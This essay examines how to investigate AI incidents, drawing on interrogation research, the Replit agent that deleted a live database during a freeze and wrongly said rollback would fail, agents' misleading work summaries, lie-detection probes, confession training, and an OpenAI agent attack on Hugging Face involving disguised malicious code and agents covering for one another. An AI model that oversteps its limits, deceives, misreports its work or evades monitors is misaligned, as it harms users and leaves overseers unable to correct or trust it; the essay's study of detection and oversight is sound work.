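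Later results have been less impressive. In another experiment, five police officers questioned 150 people who had played a computer game as either terrorists or builders. When the officers held the evidence back until late in the interview, they correctly judged 54% of the liars and 42% of the truth-tellers, no better than when they revealed it at the start. They did best when they revealed it gradually, correctly judging 67% of the liars and 74% of the truth-tellers. Research has generally supported the idea that liars contradict evidence they don't know about. It is much less certain how much this improves an interviewer's judgment, and the technique can't help if the interviewer has no reliable evidence to hold back.

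### Why innocent people confess

In 1973 Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old in Connecticut, found his mother dead at home. Police questioned him for hours and told him the polygraph showed he had killed her. He had no memory of killing her, but he came to believe he must have and signed a confession. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. A judge later ordered a new trial, and prosecutors dropped the case.

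Pressure works partly by making immediate consequences outweigh distant ones. A confession ends the interrogation now, while prison is months away, and an innocent person may expect the truth to come out before then. Claims of overwhelming evidence make denial seem pointless and can also make people doubt their own memory, as happened to Reilly.

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel showed in 1996 that innocent people can be led to confess. They told students not to press a certain key on a computer, made the computer crash, and accused them of having pressed it. None had, but 69% signed a confession. When students had been typing fast and a supposed witness said she had seen them press the key, all of them signed, and 35% invented details of how it had happened. The stakes in the experiment were trivial, but DNA tests have since cleared many people who confessed to rape or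 murder.

A false confession can be convincing because interrogators often reveal details of the crime in their questions. The suspect repeats them, and the confession seems to contain things only the culprit could know. Interrogators can prevent this by holding the evidence back, which is a good reason to do it even if it doesn't make them better at spotting liars.

### The Replit agent's confession

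In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. Despite a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory guide had explained that a rollback also reversed changes to the database.

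Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent, it admitted to "a catastrophic error in judgment" and said that it had panicked and run commands without permission.

An investigator could check the agent's claim about the commands against a log, and Lemkin disproved its claim about recovery by getting the data back. But nothing could confirm its claim that it panicked. People often use panic to excuse hasty mistakes, so a model trained on human writing might well give the same excuse regardless of what caused the deletion.

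The false claim about recovery could have been a lie, or the agent may not have known what the rollback could do. Either way, Lemkin could have lost his data by believing it. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The agent's harsh self-criticism might have made the claim harder to challenge, because people tend to trust someone who has just admitted something embarrassing.

### Where an agent's account comes from

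People often give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people explained their preference for one item over another with plausible reasons that had not affected their choice. The 2026 paper suggests that language models may do something similar, since they can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

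*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age from a piece of writing. In 603 sessions, the researchers then gave the model the correct answer and asked it to explain its reasoning. The explanations put the blame on the text or the setup in only four sessions. One model described its own reasoning as stereotyping, or used a similar word, in 68 of 114 explanations. The researchers concluded that these self-criticisms were better understood as plausible writing than as a record of how the model had reached its answer, even though they sounded perceptive. They did not test whether a model would do better on a second attempt in the same conversation after criticising itself.

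The wording of a question can also supply the answer. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), users described a personal experience and invited the model to share one too. A reasoning model invented a past on about 40% of turns, for example by claiming to have grown up around elderly people. Instructing it not to claim a past cut this to about 1%. Similarly, if an investigator asks an agent why it panicked, the agent is likely to say that it panicked.

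Even a correct answer can mislead an investigator about what the agent knew when it acted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined a model moving around a grid. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. It had access to this information but may not have used it when choosing the move. So if an agent agrees afterwards that a database was obviously live, that is weak evidence that it took this into account when deleting it.

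The agent that acted is often no longer available to question. A new session that reads the transcript is explaining another agent's behaviour, though the two have very similar habits. Investigators can partly avoid this problem by restoring the conversation to the point where the agent finished. The Hugging Face investigators could neither question a new session of the main model nor restore the original conversation. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the model was no longer available even to the company's own researchers.

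Agents also describe their work without being questioned, in the summaries they write when they finish. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out routine steps, such as opening a file, isn't dishonest. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. An agent's account may therefore be least reliable when something unexpected has happened, which is when an investigator most needs it.

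### Lie detectors that read internal activity

A probe is a small program that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers record this activity while the model answers honestly and while it lies, then train the probe to tell the two apart. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on lies in English perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But the models were small, and the researchers had told them to lie.

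An agent with aims of its own would lie without being told to, so Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something. One set of models believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. These models still used feminine endings when translating a sentence about the user into French, which is evidence that they held the belief. Such evidence matters because a model that believes a falsehood isn't lying when it repeats it. Cooney and colleagues also looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

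They then compared how the detectors did on these models with how they did on lies told on instruction. Each figure below is the average of the share of lies a detector caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | What it examines | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 85% | 52% |
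| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model is asked whether it lied | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model favours yes or no on 50 other questions | 85% | 50% |

To find out why the scores fell, Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to keep the secret about the user's sex. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85% on these models, so its score had probably fallen because of the training. The other two detectors stayed near chance, which suggests they had never learned to recognise this kind of lie.

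A fourth detector, an AI model that read the chain of thought, scored 82% on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, which partly explains the score. None of the models had learned to evade the detectors, and a model under pressure to evade them might be harder to catch. More encouragingly, across 31 models, all four detectors generally worked better on the more capable ones, though only for lies told on instruction.

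Small mistakes can also make a detector look much better than it is. The Apollo probe's inventors reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

Investigators should also ask what kind of lie a detector was trained to find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, including one where a model denies knowing the answer because the user has said he wants to cause harm. Many developers would approve of that lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who get facts wrong, and an actor's false lines aren't normally lies. In either case, a positive result would be a reason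 to look further, as a failed polygraph is, but it would not show that the model had a hidden aim.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. Another model scored the report only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the score for the answer.

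In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all tests, so the model would have failed to admit a larger share of its violations. If it broke an instruction in half of the tests, it failed to admit about 9% of its violations. OpenAI found that nearly all of these failures came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake.

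The method assumes that telling the truth is easier than telling a lie that would convince the judge. In one experiment, OpenAI used a deliberately weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to cheat on the answer, but its confessions became more accurate. The assumption is less safe for an agent that has already falsified its transcript, because it has prepared evidence to support a false account. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not try it at large scale.

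Training a model to confess to one kind of thing can also make it more willing to confess to others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple factual errors, which made them more willing to admit to hidden objectives. However, those objectives were in the models' instructions, and an objective acquired in training may be harder to bring out. The model also has to be able to put its objective into words. If it was never aware of the objective, it could answer honestly without revealing it.

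Confession training changes the model that does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an "honest persona" in an add-on that stays off while the model works normally. This could suit an investigation, since the underlying model's behaviour would not change. But investigators would still need to test whether the persona's explanations of the model's actions were accurate or only sounded franker.

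### Getting something useful from an AI suspect

An investigator can question an AI agent in ways that would be impossible with a person. Once she has shown a human suspect a recording from the office, she can't make him forget it. But she can restore an agent's conversation in 100 copies, show the evidence to some and withhold it from others, and none of them will know what the others said. She should start with an open question, such as which files the agent used and why, before asking about any particular file.

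She can also measure how readily the agent falsely confesses. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Did-You-Lie probe, they had to discard any response in which a model said it had lied after answering honestly.

Suppose a reliable outside log shows that the agent opened a payroll file but not a medical file. The investigator asks 50 copies of the agent whether they opened the payroll file and another 50 whether they opened the medical file.

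| Copies that admit opening the payroll file | Copies that admit opening the medical file | How much likelier a true admission is than a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 1.3 times |
| 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 20 times |

In the first row, the agent will agree to almost anything, so its admissions are nearly worthless. In the second, she has some reason to take an admission seriously when she asks about something the log doesn't cover, such as whether the agent sent the payroll file to anyone. But the rates may differ for that question, and 40 matching answers aren't independent evidence, because if the model misread one line of its transcript, every copy may repeat the error.

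A denial is more informative than an omission, because agents leave most of their actions out of their reports. If the agent denies opening the payroll file although its conversation records the command, the investigator should show it the entry and ask again, since it may have lost track of one command among thousands. If it then claims that another program opened the file, she can check whether such a program was running.

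Checking thousands of answers is tedious for a person, but another AI model can be an unreliable substitute. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to decide whether agents' claims matched the log, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader had found unsupported. They therefore drew no conclusions about how often agents made false claims. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem in the Hugging Face investigation, where the model reading the transcripts often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining.

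The best answers give the investigator something new to look for. If the agent mentions a second copy of the payroll file on a server nobody had thought to search, she can search that server. Finding the file there would be good evidence that the copy exists, even if the agent invented everything else it said. She would still need the server's records to find out who put it there.

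## Who should investigate, and with what access?

Serious AI incidents should have an investigator whom the developer did not choose and cannot dismiss. So far, developers have mostly investigated incidents themselves or invited outsiders to do it. The developer has the model, the logs and usually the computers, so even an invited outsider who is good at re-running events and questioning agents can do only what the developer allows.

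### The inquiry at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is fair, but OpenAI had an interest in a yes answer because outsiders had designed the test.

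OpenAI gave the three investigators two days at its offices, then invited them back for two more two-day visits, partly to fill gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

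The investigators checked the transcripts for completeness by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check is useful because the messages and the transcripts were separate records, although OpenAI supplied both.

The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it meant they could not re-run the event with changes. They had to infer the model's motives from what it had written and done.

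METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from chains of thought in the published report, whereas the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

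### The analyst was also a suspect

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one and about 65 working years for all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

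Some of the analysis was wrong. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a more worrying case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless label. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that wrote up the incident did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues had another copy review the episode, and it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Those agents were accomplices, so their approval was a poor reason to play down the behaviour.

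They saw no sign that either copy had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about so many agents helping one another might have made GPT-5.6 Sol more inclined to cover for those agents.

An AI analyst can mislead an investigator even if it shares none of the suspect's aims. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which search chains of thought for sabotage and recklessness after the event, would have caught its own incidents. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. In its search for further incidents, Anthropic had also used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged.

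An investigator could have a model from another developer read the same transcripts as the AI analyst, then start her own review with the passages on which the two models disagree. She could also plant staged deceptions, as developers can to test a detector, but an analyst that reports those might still protect a real accomplice. She should therefore read a random sample of excerpts herself, because otherwise she will see only what the analyst selects.

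### Was the inquiry too narrow?

Critics complained that the inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of its infrastructure after July 13. The inquiry's terms also excluded how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Some critics objected to calling the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could remove material from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

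These complaints are mostly fair. The end date weakened even the answers to questions that were in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had administrator access to the computers that hosted it and could have edited or deleted messages first. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not check, because they had no transcripts from those days.

The investigators say openly that they accepted the terms because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and because they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Accepting was probably right, since refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. But investigators should not have to worry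 about whether the company will invite them back.

### How other investigators stay independent

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate crashes without an invitation. It became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, which left it freer to criticise the department's aviation regulators. It can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over records, but it cannot prosecute anyone. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead, and the NTSB may continue its own investigation.

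The NTSB needs help from Boeing's engineers to understand a Boeing aircraft. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute experts and propose findings, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the report itself. AI investigators will probably need the developer's researchers at least as much, so a similar arrangement would make sense.

Financial auditors have a weaker position, because the company they check pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence of how much this matters than the Madoff and Wirecard cases, where auditors failed for several reasons. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about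 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say how much each one helped.

An organisation that investigates itself can also control what outsiders see. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted cases in which it had an interest. South Yorkshire Police were responsible for controlling the crowd at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989, when a crush led to 97 deaths, and they collected their own officers' statements afterwards. In 2012 an independent panel found that 164 statements had been substantially altered, including 116 in which comments unfavourable to the police had been removed or changed. The original public inquiry still blamed police failures because it had plenty of other evidence, but someone investigating an AI incident may have only what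 the developer provides.

Self-investigation can fail even when no one is dishonest. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR led Anthropic to find that set in August, and it discovered its fourth incident there.

### What the law requires

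The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring investigation. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposed private data might or might not qualify.

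Under a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, developers should send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that conceals its part in an incident therefore delays the report. Developers should later provide a root cause analysis, which they write themselves.

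The European Commission can go further. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers exist mainly to check compliance with the Act and to investigate large-scale risks, but the Commission could use them after a serious incident.

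The Act also has a useful rule about evidence. After an incident, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. It would make sense to extend this rule to every powerful model, since an agent taking a cybersecurity test inside an AI company would not normally count as high-risk.

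Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Few reporting laws address concealment by an AI system so directly. However, the developer makes the first judgment about whether the risk was high enough. Illinois has an AI audit law, and audits could help by checking before an incident that a developer keeps the records an investigator would need, but they are not a substitute for an investigation.

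The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it did not start as an investigation of that incident.

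### Outsiders with desks inside

AI companies have promised more than most of these laws require. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's permission to publish.

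UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

These terms are much better than earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only that report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much deeper access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made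 METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a report about how quickly AI is improving. Applying it to an incident investigation would be much more damaging, because training details are both valuable to competitors and a likely place to find the cause. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI removed some context about how its research model was trained and used.

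Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave and the regulator can punish it for ignoring them, whereas METR's evaluators are embedded by agreement. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also come to adopt the staff's views, so it would be sensible to rotate the evaluators.

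METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents is a test of how much access a developer will give after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wants for such investigations. The table compares three of the items with what METR had at OpenAI and what Anthropic agreed to provide, according to Anthropic and Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line*.

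| What METR wants | At OpenAI | Promised at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Permission to run the models |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | All transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |

METR also wants to search training data for earlier examples of the misbehaviour. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope of the OpenAI investigation. The Anthropic investigation can run beyond eight weeks only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

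### Would compulsory access keep companies quiet?

An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about being invited back. But a company that expects every report to lead to an on-site investigation may report fewer incidents, or look less hard for them.

How much this matters depends on who else would notice the incident. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could therefore hardly have kept the attack secret. Anthropic, by contrast, found its incidents by searching its own records. When it disclosed the first three in July, it said the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything. If an agent quietly spoils research inside the company that built it, there may be no outside victim to notice.

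Aviation combines compulsory investigation with protection for people who report their own mistakes. An airline cannot refuse an investigation of a fatal crash, but American pilots can report lesser mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

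AI regulators could make investigation compulsory when an agent harms outsiders, escapes its test environment or falsifies records. They could also protect companies that report near misses. The penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than any penalty a company faces after reporting one. The law would also have to require developers to log what their agents do, since otherwise they could avoid scrutiny by keeping no records.

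Companies might disclose less voluntarily if they can also be forced to cooperate. That is a good reason to limit compulsory investigations to serious incidents, but a weak reason to have none, because voluntary access is most likely to fail when the evidence is worst for the company.

### The minimum an investigator needs

As soon as the developer suspects an incident, it should preserve the weights of every model involved and the settings and tools the agents used. The developer can encrypt the weights as long as the investigator can have them decrypted and run on computers with no outside connection. Without the weights, the investigator may be unable to tell a mistake from a misaligned act.

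The investigator also needs complete records from before, during and after the incident, including ordinary runs for comparison. She, rather than the developer, should decide how to search them, because a developer that searches only for known signs of a break-in will miss anything it did not expect. She should check that the records are complete by choosing events at random, preferably from an outside company's logs, and looking for them in the records.

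The right to run tests is little use without enough computing power. Six days of work at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI, mostly for reading and analysis, and re-running long events hundreds of times could cost far more. A public investigator would need her own budget or a legal right to use the developer's computers. The developer could object that a test was dangerous, but should not be able to refuse one because the result might be embarrassing.

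Finally, the investigator must be free to publish her conclusions. The developer can correct factual errors and ask her to withhold material such as customers' data or working attack methods, but a third party should settle any dispute. If she finds that the developer's training caused the behaviour, she should be able to say so and explain her evidence, even if she has to leave out details that would help a competitor.
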